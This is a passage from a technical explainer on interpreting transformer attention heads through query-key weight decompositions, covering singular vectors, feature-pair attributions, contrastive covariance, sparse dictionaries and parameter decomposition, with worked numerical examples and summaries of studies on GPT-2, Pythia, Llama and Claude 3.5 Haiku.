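Suppose there are only two query features, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Then

$$S_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_Q^{-1} a_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1.33 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

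The singular vector has a dot product of exactly zero with $a_2$, so $a_2$ alone doesn't trigger the head. But the singular vector is 53 degrees away from $a_1$, the feature it detects. Multiplying it by $S_Q$ recovers the direction of $a_1$, but this requires knowing $S_Q$.

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $S_Q$ and $S_K$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors point exactly along $a_1$ and $b_1$. The ten opposite pairs in the toy model are spread this way.

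The proof uses the fact that the loss is lowest when the head's weights equal the target weights for every possible set of tokens. For each query, the scores from the learned and whitened matrices can then differ only by a constant, which cancels when one key's score is subtracted from another's. Since the queries and the differences between keys together span every direction, the two matrices must be equal. However, the proof takes its target weights from the whitened matrix, which is the least-squares solution for scoring the attended pair 1 and all others 0. That is a sensible target but not the only one. The theorem therefore shows that softmax training recovers the whitened matrix, but the whitening comes from the choice of target.

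To estimate how uneven a real model's features are, the researchers substituted the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In GPT-2 small, the most crowded direction's excess over the average is 10 to 55 times the average, depending on the layer. Their bound on the angle between a feature and a singular vector is informative only up to an excess of about 0.11 times the average, so it doesn't cover GPT-2 small. In a simulation, they froze the toy features, stretched them along one random direction by amounts up to 50 on the same scale, and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and singular vectors still stayed above 0.75. The simulation didn't test features that are uneven in many directions at once, as real ones probably are.

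### Why attended features move to right angles

One head can align with several feature pairs only if the query features are nearly orthogonal to each other and the key features are too. In the toy model, two losses produce this arrangement. The attention loss turns the singular vectors towards the features, starting with the strongest pair. The recovery loss then pushes the other features away from those already aligned, because overlap makes the strengths harder to recover. In the run with four pairs, the second feature moved abruptly just after its singular vector had settled.

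A further theorem covers a small case with two pairs, where the head is fixed, the first pair is already aligned, and the second pair can move under a penalty for overlap. If a right-angled position allows the lowest possible attention loss, the best solution must use it.

The toy model has one head, but GPT-2 small has 144. Each can match as many as 64 pairs of features, and they all read from a residual stream of 768 dimensions. That is too few dimensions for all the features the heads use to be at right angles to each other. At best, the features used by the same head can be.

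Even a single head can have more feature pairs to match than it has dimensions. In heads with five dimensions and up to ten attended pairs, each of the strongest pairs had its own pair of singular vectors, while the weakest shared the last one. The head then confuses those weak pairs and can match the query feature of one with the key feature of another. Rotary embeddings did less harm. In a small run, the singular vectors of the query-key matrix for distance zero still lined up with the features, and training put the position-independent pairs in the slowly rotating planes.

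### Splitting the lead over rival keys

Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so whether they align with singular vectors has to be tested indirectly. If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, and those features align with singular vectors, one or two terms of the singular value decomposition should account for most of the attention score. This is called sparse attention decomposition.

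The raw score is the wrong number to split, as the two-term example showed: its largest term was the same for both keys and had no influence on the weights. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore split a token's lead over the average of its $m-1$ rivals:

$$s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l\neq j} s_{il} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)\Big(v_k \cdot \Big(x_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \neq j} x_l\Big)\Big)$$

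They call this lead relative attention. It is positive whenever the token gets more than an equal share of the weight. The drawback of averaging the other tokens' scores is that one token with a similar score can get half the weight and still hardly change the average of a thousand scores.

In the toy model, the split became sparse during training when an attended pair was present, and the size of each term followed the strength of its features. When no attended pair was present, the split stayed spread out.

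### The test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Pythia-160M is a small language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella gave it one prompt of the Mary-and-John type and looked at 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. They measured sparsity by

$$S = \frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_k |t_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k t_k^2}$$

where $t_k$ are the $n$ terms. $S$ is 1 if all terms have the same size and $1/n$ if only one differs from zero. On average over the heads, it fell during training along much the same curve as in the toy model, though some heads stayed spread out. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. In GPT-2 small, with 128 prompts, the number was also low for most heads.

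The counts of terms have the weakness described above, so the control matters more. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared. It should have survived if a few large singular values caused it. The largest terms also often came from some of the smallest singular values.

The trained singular directions suit the tokens of this task much better than random ones do, which supports alignment but doesn't prove it. Nobody checked whether a feature lies along any of them, and the Pythia curves were computed from a single sentence. The paper suggests that some singular vectors may instead follow directions common to very many features.

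### Where singular vectors mislead

When features overlap, which is the case whitening describes, a singular vector may point well away from the feature it detects. Reading the vector as the feature would then put part of another feature, with a negative sign, into the description. Features that always occur together are a worse problem, because no training text separates them and so training does not lead the head to distinguish them.

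Singular vectors are also hard to interpret when their singular values are nearly equal. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, one can rotate $u_1$ and $u_2$ by any angle, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle, without changing the matrix. If the values are merely close, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors a lot. For example, the matrix with 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.05 rotates them by 22.5 degrees. With 10 and 5 on the diagonal, the same change rotates them by about half a degree. So a head that gives equal weight to two pairs of features may have singular vectors that mix them. In that case, only the plane spanned by $u_1$ and $u_2$ and the plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$ are safe to interpret. The toy runs don't test this, because every pair in them has a different target score.

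Heads that match identical tokens are an extreme example. To recognise any repeated token, a head's query-key matrix must be close to the identity on a large subspace. Its singular values there are nearly equal, its singular vectors are almost arbitrary, and every score is a sum of many terms. Listing individual directions therefore won't reveal the head's function, even though that function is simple. Head 3.0 in GPT-2 fits this description.

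A large singular value does not always affect attention. It measures how strongly the matrix would respond to a direction, but the tokens may never vary in that direction. For instance, a term with a huge singular value would change no attention weight if it depended only on the coordinate sum that layer normalisation removes. Many researchers also fold the biases into a slightly larger matrix before decomposing it, as Franco and Crovella did. That matrix includes the key bias, which softmax cancels in a model like GPT-2, so a term with no effect on the attention weights can alter the singular vectors. One way to account for the data is to use the covariance of actual queries and keys, as Lee and colleagues do.

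### Tests on single directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how few directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They decomposed every head's query-key and output-value matrices and the feed-forward matrices, then trained a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each singular term. The training pushed the multipliers toward zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the Mary-and-John task, about 9 percent of the directions survived. The pruned model gave the same answer as the original 77 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 70 percent, compared with the original's 79 percent. On a task of continuing with a larger number, about 5 percent of the directions survived, and the two models agreed only 33 percent of the time. The directions chosen by training reproduced the model's predictions much better than those with the largest singular values,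 another sign that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters.

A mask identifies a set of directions that together account for most of the behavior, but it doesn't establish what each one does, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. In head 9.6, for example, they found a direction on which names have positive values and action words have negative ones, but they didn't trace its effect through the rest of the model.

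Franco, Rohr and colleagues handle biases and rotations in a way that gives each head one matrix, and they test how single directions affect the attention weight. For a head that attends strongly to one token, they start with the vectors that earlier components of the model, such as heads and feed-forward blocks, added to the residual stream. They project each of these vectors onto each singular vector, which gives one candidate per component and direction. They estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove candidates in order of this estimate, recomputing softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed candidates as the cause of the attention. Repeating this for the components involved gives a circuit for one prompt.

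Most of the connections found this way use a single singular direction. The procedure favours short lists of directions because it stops as soon as the weight has dropped. That drop is guaranteed by design, so it does not show whether the selected parts affect the model's answer. Removing them often changed performance on the Mary-and-John task measurably, although the altered vectors kept a cosine near 0.99 with the originals. Across languages, the model often reused the same heads for this task but with different directions, which a list of important heads would not show.

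They also had a language model describe each connection from the texts where it was strongest, then checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63 percent of the connections in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, apply similar automatic descriptions to the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. They compare each pair of singular vectors to a lock and key, in that one token can pass information to another only if the two fit the same pair. In one head of layer 11, the second pair connects festival words in the query token with months, holidays and seasonal events in the key token. At "pumpkin", this head attends to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the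 pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Other pairs in the same head relate to places, so a single name for the head would be wrong.

Cho and colleagues warn against treating high scores for such descriptions as evidence, since the same tools produce plausible descriptions of random directions. The deletion is better evidence, though it concerns the attention, not the model's answer. Their formula for the head also leaves out the rotary embedding, so it is exact only at distance zero. Looking at only the top three vectors also misses the small singular values that often accounted for the attention in Pythia.

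### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Singular vectors give the features that a head connects. A simpler split of the same matrix describes whether the connection runs both ways. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$W_{QK} = S + N, \qquad S = \tfrac12\big(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\big), \qquad N = \tfrac12\big(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\big)$$

Swapping the query and key tokens leaves the contribution of $S$ unchanged, since $x^\top S y = y^\top S x$, and reverses the sign of the contribution of $N$. For the matrix used earlier,

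$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -4 \\ 8 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -6 \\ 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A query token $(1,0)$ and a key token $(0,1)$ have a query-key dot product of $2 - 6 = -4$, which becomes $2 + 6 = 8$ when the tokens swap roles. The symmetric part $S$ favours attention between the two in both directions, while the antisymmetric part favours only one direction. A token's score with itself comes entirely from $S$. Under a causal mask, mutual attention means only that the later token's query matches the earlier token's key, whichever order the two appear in.

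The symmetry of a matrix constrains its singular vectors. In a symmetric matrix, one can choose the singular vectors so that $v_k$ equals $u_k$ or $-u_k$. The head attends to tokens that share a feature with the query token if the sign is positive, and avoids them if it is negative. In an antisymmetric matrix, nonzero singular values come in equal pairs, so their individual singular vectors are never unique. If $u$ in the query token raises the score of $v$ in the key token, then $v$ in the query token lowers the score of $u$ in the key token by the same amount.

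Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, connect the symmetry of $W_{QK}$ with what a model is trained to predict. Each time token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to $W_{QK}$. A model such as BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so two tokens help to predict each other. The updates contain $x_i x_j^\top$ and $x_j x_i^\top$ in similar amounts, so their sum is roughly symmetric. A model that predicts the next word only uses earlier tokens to predict later ones. They prove that in this case large columns should become more common than large rows.

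Saponati and colleagues measure symmetry by a number proportional to $(\|S\|^2 - \|N\|^2)/\|W_{QK}\|^2$, where $S$ and $N$ are the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of $W_{QK}$ and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is positive if the symmetric part dominates and about zero for a random matrix. Bidirectional models scored higher than next-word models across many families, including BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, and also for images and sound. When the researchers trained 12-layer models of both types from scratch, the difference developed during training. Starting a bidirectional model with symmetric matrices improved its results on language tasks. They score one matrix per layer and report the median over layers, so an individual head can look quite different.

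Their second measure, directionality, compares the unusually long columns of the matrix with the unusually long rows. It doesn't measure the antisymmetric part, since a purely antisymmetric matrix has zero directionality because each column is the negative of the matching row and so has the same length. Directionality also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream changes the lengths of rows and columns but not the symmetry score. Long columns in next-word models indicate that a few coordinates of the key token's vector strongly influence the attention scores, which may be due as much to those coordinates as to one-way attention.

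## Explaining a score by the features of the two tokens

Interpreting a singular vector requires studying the texts in which it matters. Another approach starts from features that already have a meaning, or at least a label, and uses $W_{QK}$ to compute how much each pair of features adds to a score.

### One term for every pair of features

Suppose a token's vector is a sum of feature directions $d_a$, each with a strength $f_a$ that depends on the token and its context. A constant vector $c$ is the same for every token, and a remainder $\varepsilon$ holds whatever the features miss:

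$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + c + \varepsilon_i$$

The dot product of query and key then splits into one term for each part of the query token paired with each part of the key token. The pairs of features contribute

$$\sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\, G_{ab}, \qquad G_{ab} = d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

$G$ is a token table with features in place of tokens. It depends only on the weights, while the feature strengths come from the text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the query and key halves separately by multiplying a feature's direction by the next layer's $W_Q$ or $W_K$. This shows how the feature would change a token's query or key without running the model on any text.

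For an example with two features, $A = (1,0)$ and $B = (0,1)$, let

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query token contains $A$ with strength 2, $B$ with strength 1 and the constant $(1,0)$. The key token contains $A$ with strength 3, $B$ with strength 1 and a remainder of $(0.5, 0)$. (Softmax cancels the constant on the key side, so the example omits it.)

| | $A$ in the key | $B$ in the key | Remainder of the key |
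|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ in the query | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| $B$ in the query | −3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Constant in the query | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The nine terms add up to 18.5. Most of this comes from $A$ matching $A$. The constant adds another 6, and any key with the same amount of $A$ would get that 6 from any query. The first two columns add up to 16, so the features and the constant account for 86 percent of the dot product.

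That percentage can be misleading, because a method can explain most of a score and still miss most of the reason one key got more weight than another. Suppose a second key contains only $A$, also with strength 3. Its dot product is 12 − 3 + 6 = 15, so the first key scores 3.5 higher. Only 1 of that difference comes from a pair of features, $B$ with $B$, and the other 2.5 comes from the remainder.

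The formula holds for any set of directions, including meaningless ones, so its value depends on where the features come from.

### Features defined by a contrast

Lee and colleagues let the researcher define a feature by choosing examples. To find out where a head compares some property $z$, they take many queries and pair each with two keys. In the matched key, $z$ has the same value as in the query, and in the mismatched key it has a different one. Everything else about the two keys stays the same. They then average the products of queries and keys over each set and subtract:

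$$C^+ = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big], \qquad C^- = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big], \qquad \Delta C = C^+ - C^-$$

They call $\Delta C$ the contrastive covariance, though they use the word loosely, since they don't subtract the means.

Take a head with two dimensions, where a query is $(z, w)$ and a key is $(2z', w')$. All four numbers are 1 or −1, and $z$ is unrelated to $w$ and $w'$. If $w'$ equals $w$ in three quarters of the pairs, the average of $ww'$ is 0.5, and

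$$C^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^- = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second property contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels. $\Delta C$ has one nonzero singular value, so the head uses one dimension for $z$. The corresponding singular vectors give the direction of $z$ among the queries and among the keys. With real data no singular value is exactly zero, so Lee and colleagues count how many of the largest are needed for their squares to reach 99 percent of the sum of all the squares.

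The first test of this method was a retrieval task where the right answer was known. Each sequence has 16 positions, each holding a 32-dimensional vector that combines two hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with one of ten labels and some noise. $z_1$ is a list of $r_1$ signs and $z_2$ is a list of $r_2$ signs, where each sign is 1 or −1. The query vector contains the same $z_1$ and $z_2$ as one of the 16 positions, encoded by different random matrices, and the head must attend to that position and return its label. A second version of the task uses normally distributed numbers instead of signs. Heads with 8 or 16 dimensions reached 99 percent accuracy, except in the second version, where the 8-dimensional heads reached only about 85 percent.

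The method recovered both ranks and the right subspaces as long as $r_1 + r_2$ was smaller than the head dimension. In one head with $r_1 = 3$, the components of the queries and keys in the recovered subspace formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three signs. Matching queries and keys fell into the same cluster.

To check that the head uses these subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped the components in them between the key at the correct position and a key at another position. On 51,200 test samples, swapping the components for both variables moved all the attention to the other position. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size moved much less of it. The random comparison becomes less informative as $r_1 + r_2$ approaches the head dimension, because a random subspace of that size covers nearly the whole key.

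### More features than the head has dimensions

The method failed to recover the ranks when $r_1 + r_2$ exceeded the head dimension. In that case, the head stores the two variables in superposition, with overlapping directions in its space of queries and keys. In the second version of the task, the table $G$ for heads with enough dimensions had large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so each coordinate of a variable matched only itself. For heads with too few dimensions, $G$ also showed interactions between coordinates of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

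Even in the clean case, the researchers had treated $z_1$ as one feature, but the head handled its coordinates separately because they were independent. The method returns the subspace that the person asked about, which may not be the unit the head works with.

Superposition makes some mistakes unavoidable in the version with signs. Let $z$ be the full list of $r_1 + r_2$ signs in the query and $z'$ the list in a key, so that the dot product is $z^\top G z'$, ignoring noise. For the exact match to score above every other possible key, flipping any single sign in the key must lower the score. This holds for every query only if

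$$G_{ii} > \sum_{j \ne i} |G_{ji}| \quad \text{for all } i$$

A matrix with such a dominant diagonal has full rank, here $r_1 + r_2$, but the rank of $G$ can't exceed the head dimension. A head with fewer than $r_1 + r_2$ dimensions must give some wrong key at least as high a score as the right one. It can still be accurate because that wrong key is seldom present. With six signs in each variable there are 4,096 possible keys, and a sequence contains only 16 of them. Lee and colleagues suspect that softmax also helps, since it suppresses all but the highest scores.

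### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, two much larger language models, starting with heads that pick out list items of a requested category. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with a list of items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, followed by the name of a category. They used the last token as the query, items of the requested category as matched keys and all other items as mismatched keys. In Llama, $\Delta C$ had rank one for each of five categories. Swapping two items' components in the subspace spanned by these five directions shifted attention from one category to another, far more than the same swap in a random subspace did. But some attention didn't shift, so the heads probably use other features too.

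The second case is binding, or keeping track of what belongs with what. A prompt lists nine objects and their boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and asks where one of them is. A model can find the box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. For place, Lee and colleagues compared the box at the right place with boxes at other places. For identity, they made a copy of each prompt in which another object, such as a pen, replaced the jam, and compared the box of the original object with the box of the object asked about in the copy. In the nine Llama heads that attended to the right box often enough, the subspace for place usually had 2 or 3 dimensions and the one for identity 9 or 10. Swapping the components in either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. They repeated the experiments on Qwen.

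The subspaces also allow a partial explanation of a single score. One projects the query onto the subspace for place, then projects what is left onto the subspace for identity, and keeps the rest:

$$q = q_{\text{place}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

The score splits the same way because it is linear in the query. Lee and colleagues show this for only one example, not as an average over many texts, and part of the scores in that example remains unexplained. The place component also adds to the score of one wrong box there, and the identity component adds to the score of another. These contributions would hardly be visible in the attention weights.

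These shares depend on the order of projection and the choice of coordinates. If the two subspaces overlap, the common part is counted toward whichever one we project out first. The projection also relies on right angles between queries, and the changes of coordinates described earlier don't preserve them, even if we allow only the few that are compatible with rotary embeddings.

### Training a dictionary on the attention pattern

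Researchers who don't know what to contrast can learn the features instead, usually with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions. Training one on queries or keys wastes much of its capacity, according to *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Keys differ in many ways that don't affect attention, partly because the residual stream carries information meant for later layers.

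Many differences that do change the scores still barely change the weights after softmax. Suppose a key's score is 12 below the highest, and a dictionary's error of 3 makes it only 9 below. The key's weight rises from 0.000006 to 0.0001. The same error matters much more when two keys are tied, because it changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.95 and 0.05. A sparse autoencoder trained to reproduce keys can have the same loss for both errors.

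The proposed method therefore trains two dictionaries together, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention pattern $A$. The main loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $A$ and the reconstructed pattern $\hat A$,

$$\sum_j A_{ij} \log \frac{A_{ij}}{\hat A_{ij}}$$

which is about 0.0001 for the first error above and 0.86 for the second. A penalty keeps the number of active features small. Two further terms combine reconstructed queries with the original keys and the reverse. Without them, the dictionaries could learn queries and keys in rotated coordinates, since rotating both leaves the pattern unchanged.

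This gives two sets of features but doesn't show which query features matter to which key features. The largest entries of the table $G$ are a poor guide, because it contains neither the typical strengths of the features nor whether they ever occur in the same text. Two features that never meet can have a large entry at no cost. In a second step, the researchers therefore train a mask with one multiplier for every pair of features and every head. The dot product becomes

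$$\sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, m_{ab}\, G_{ab}\, f_b(x_j)$$

The loss again compares attention patterns and adds a penalty that pushes the multipliers $m_{ab}$ towards zero, so only pairs that help reproduce the pattern keep a nonzero multiplier.

They tried this on three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary, 14 to 20 of them active at a time. With 12 heads, there are 69 million possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. Masking left between 25,000 and 51,000 of these, less than 0.1 percent. Much of the reduction came from features that had stopped activating. Only 144 to 270 query features and 256 to 524 key features were still in use, depending on the layer. When the researchers instead trained dictionaries to reproduce the queries and keys, they needed about 16,000 features to get similarly accurate attention patterns, though they spent little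 time tuning that version.

The reconstructed patterns kept almost all of the model's performance, measured against a baseline that deletes the patterns. That baseline is fairly lenient, because deleting attention patterns harms GPT-2 less than deleting other components does. The method's rediscovery of known behaviour is better evidence. In heads 10.0 and 10.7, which earlier work on the Mary-and-John task had linked to copying names and to suppressing copies, the most active pair had a key feature that fires on names. Another query feature, active on titles that should precede a name, also attended to this key feature.

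One of the most frequently active query features matched a key feature that is active only on BOS, the token at the start of the text. The query feature may direct attention to BOS as an attention sink when no other token is relevant to the head, which would explain why it is active so often. The researchers could not interpret many other features and pairs, and they suspect that better training would change some of the counts.

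### Aunt Sally and the right answer

Kamath and colleagues use ordinary sparse autoencoders, trained on the residual stream at every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They expand both token vectors and list the terms of

$$\Big(\sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + c + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_b f_b(x_j)\, d_b + c + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

by size, calling them query-key attributions. To decide which heads are worth examining, they compute how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one token and a feature at another.

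In one prompt, the speaker mentions loving to visit Aunt Sally, and the text later ends at a second "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to "Sally" partly because of the general preference for names mentioned earlier, and partly because a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle is active there. Earlier heads produce that feature. At "Sally", their queries contain a feature for first names, which matches a key feature for titles that precede a name, so they attend to "Aunt" and copy the information to "Sally". This is the two-step mechanism of an induction head, except that it matches features rather than the identical tokens matched in the toy version.

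To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of the heads. They suspect that later heads compensate for the altered ones, since changing fewer than half as many heads was enough when they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed.

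If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after "Aunt Mary", two separate feature matches raise the attention score for "Sue". The current token "Mary" matches a feature for tokens that follow "Mary", and both tokens share a feature for relatives' names, which matches itself. The cross terms are weak, so a single pair of query and key directions can't describe this score.

In another prompt, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Some heads attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active on its tokens. The constant on the query side already favours this feature, and a feature indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthens this effect. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it to A or C, Haiku's answer changed. They couldn't fully trace how the feature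 arises at "1945", because the remainders of the sparse autoencoders obscured the inputs from other tokens.

When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses two groups of heads: one attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and the other when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. The pair yellow–banana raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, while red–banana does the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, while leaving the prompt unchanged, changed Haiku's answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

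The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ also distinguish the two groups, without using any features. They are mostly positive in the heads where a fit raises the score and mostly negative in those where a mismatch raises it.

### Why the other keys lost

Explaining one score does not fully explain an attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues name this as a limit of their method. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every token, but have no automatic way to find the negative terms that matter.

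*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Haiku's heads, gives a serious example of this problem. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one does not. In 98 percent of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. After subtracting averages, the country's query had a cosine of about zero with the keys of foreign cities but −0.47 with those of its own cities. The foreign city gets the most weight because the head lowers the scores of the others, so the foreign city's own score explains little of the attention.

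With a single rival $l$, the remedy is to split the lead, as in the example with features $A$ and $B$:

$$\sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, G_{ab}\,\big(f_b(x_j) - f_b(x_l)\big)$$

In a long text there are thousands of possible rivals, and the important one may differ from query to query.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such rivals in the weights of GPT-2 small. They describe a head's output with rules, such as "a Canadian city followed by 'speaks' raises 'English'". For each rule, they searched for a distractor, a key feature that has a larger entry in $G$ than the rule's own key feature for the same query feature, but the opposite effect on the output. "Montreal" might be one, since it would suppress "English". Texts that contained the distractor as well as the rule's features tended to activate the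 output feature less. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with a distractor as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Either way, competition between keys is common even in the simplest layer. Studying only the texts that activate a feature most strongly would miss this competition, because those texts usually don't contain the distractor.

Attributions for single examples also don't give a general rule for when a head attends. Another of Haiku's heads attends from the second token of a split year to the first, as from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The attributions show the expected pair of features. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the attributions had not indicated.

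They also returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. In each example, the head's keys marked some content as relevant, and its queries indicated that the model was about to use that content. They looked for features that the head's key matrix maps to almost the same direction as the "correct answer" feature. The features they found were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream.

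This could be superposition, as in the toy task, with unrelated features sharing too few dimensions. It could also be generalisation, if the head treats all of these features as cases of relevant content. The cosines alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Most of the neighbouring features have related meanings, which favours generalisation, and Luger and colleagues lean towards that explanation without being sure.

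### What each method presupposes

To use contrastive covariance, a researcher must already suspect which property a head compares and be able to write prompts that vary only that property. If two properties change together, the recovered subspace contains both. But the method needs no dictionary, and if a property occupies several dimensions, it recovers them together. A dictionary of single directions has to split the ten dimensions for an object's identity across several entries, and it is then easy to miss that those entries are related.

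Learned dictionaries can reveal features nobody thought to test for, as with the heads that check whether a banana is yellow. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream learns to reconstruct the whole vector, and its reconstruction error may contain the very information a head uses. Training on the attention pattern avoids much of this problem, but it requires a separate pair of dictionaries for every layer and has been tried on only one small model.

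Explaining a score with dictionary features also depends on how those features are labelled. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but Liu and Deng object that these texts don't show what the feature does once it is active. A feature can change where a head attends without corresponding to any recognisable word. The "correct answer" label has better support than most, because moving that feature to another option changed Haiku's answer.

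## Decomposing the weights or training them to be sparse

A feature dictionary describes a model's activations but leaves its weight matrices dense. To make the matrices readable, researchers either split trained weights into simple parts or train a new model in which most weights are zero.

### Splitting trained weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their four-layer language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of rank-one parts and a small remainder:

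$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

A part computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ from its input $x$ and outputs $u_c$ multiplied by that number. So $v_c$ is the direction the part reads, and $u_c$ is the direction it writes.

Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts for any given token and the others can be removed without changing the prediction. A second network, trained together with the parts, estimates how necessary each part is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1 called the causal importance. Training multiplies each part by a mask between $g$ and 1, so a part with $g=1$ stays intact, while one with $g=0$ may be weakened or removed. The loss measures how far the masked model's predictions move from the original's, and a penalty keeps the importances small. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance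 of zero.

VPD requires the unneeded parts to be removable in any combination. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3 from it. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed all the unneeded parts together could classify both as unneeded. Removing just one shifts the logit by 3, so VPD has to treat both as important. There are too many combinations to try, so training draws some masks at random and finds others through an adversarial search (the "adversarial" in the method's name), which uses gradient ascent to look for the masks that damage the prediction most.

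If the output didn't have to stay correct no matter which combination of unimportant parts is left on, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with a separate part for each training text that reproduces the model's answer and is important only for that text. It would score perfectly but explain nothing about the model. It fails under VPD because leaving on the parts for other texts ruins the output.

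VPD adds a further penalty to discourage parts that combine unrelated functions. If two parts are each fully important on 100 tokens, with no tokens in common, merging them leaves the total importance at 200. The further penalty for each part is therefore its total importance times the base-2 logarithm of one plus that total. This gives about 1,332 for the two separate parts together and 1,530 for the merged part. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty after seeing parts that did one thing when $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative, a weakness that singular vectors share.

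### What singular vectors cannot represent

Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, limited in number by the rank of the matrix, and computed without regard to what later layers do with the output. VPD's parts can overlap and outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix.

Take a matrix that handles three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87), \qquad \sum_c v_c v_c^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

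The singular value decomposition gives two directions, and because the singular values are equal, these can be any perpendicular pair. The decomposition therefore doesn't reveal the three features. VPD could list all three parts, but only if the rest of the model is insensitive to their overlap. For the input $v_1$, the full output is $(1.5, 0)$. Removing the other two parts changes it to $(1, 0)$, and removing only the second changes it to about $(1.25, 0.43)$. If either change alters the prediction, the other two parts count as important for this input too.

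Singular vectors reproduce the matrix exactly and require no training, while VPD needs a long training run with five loss terms. The researcher also has to choose the relative weights of those terms.

### How query and key parts pair up

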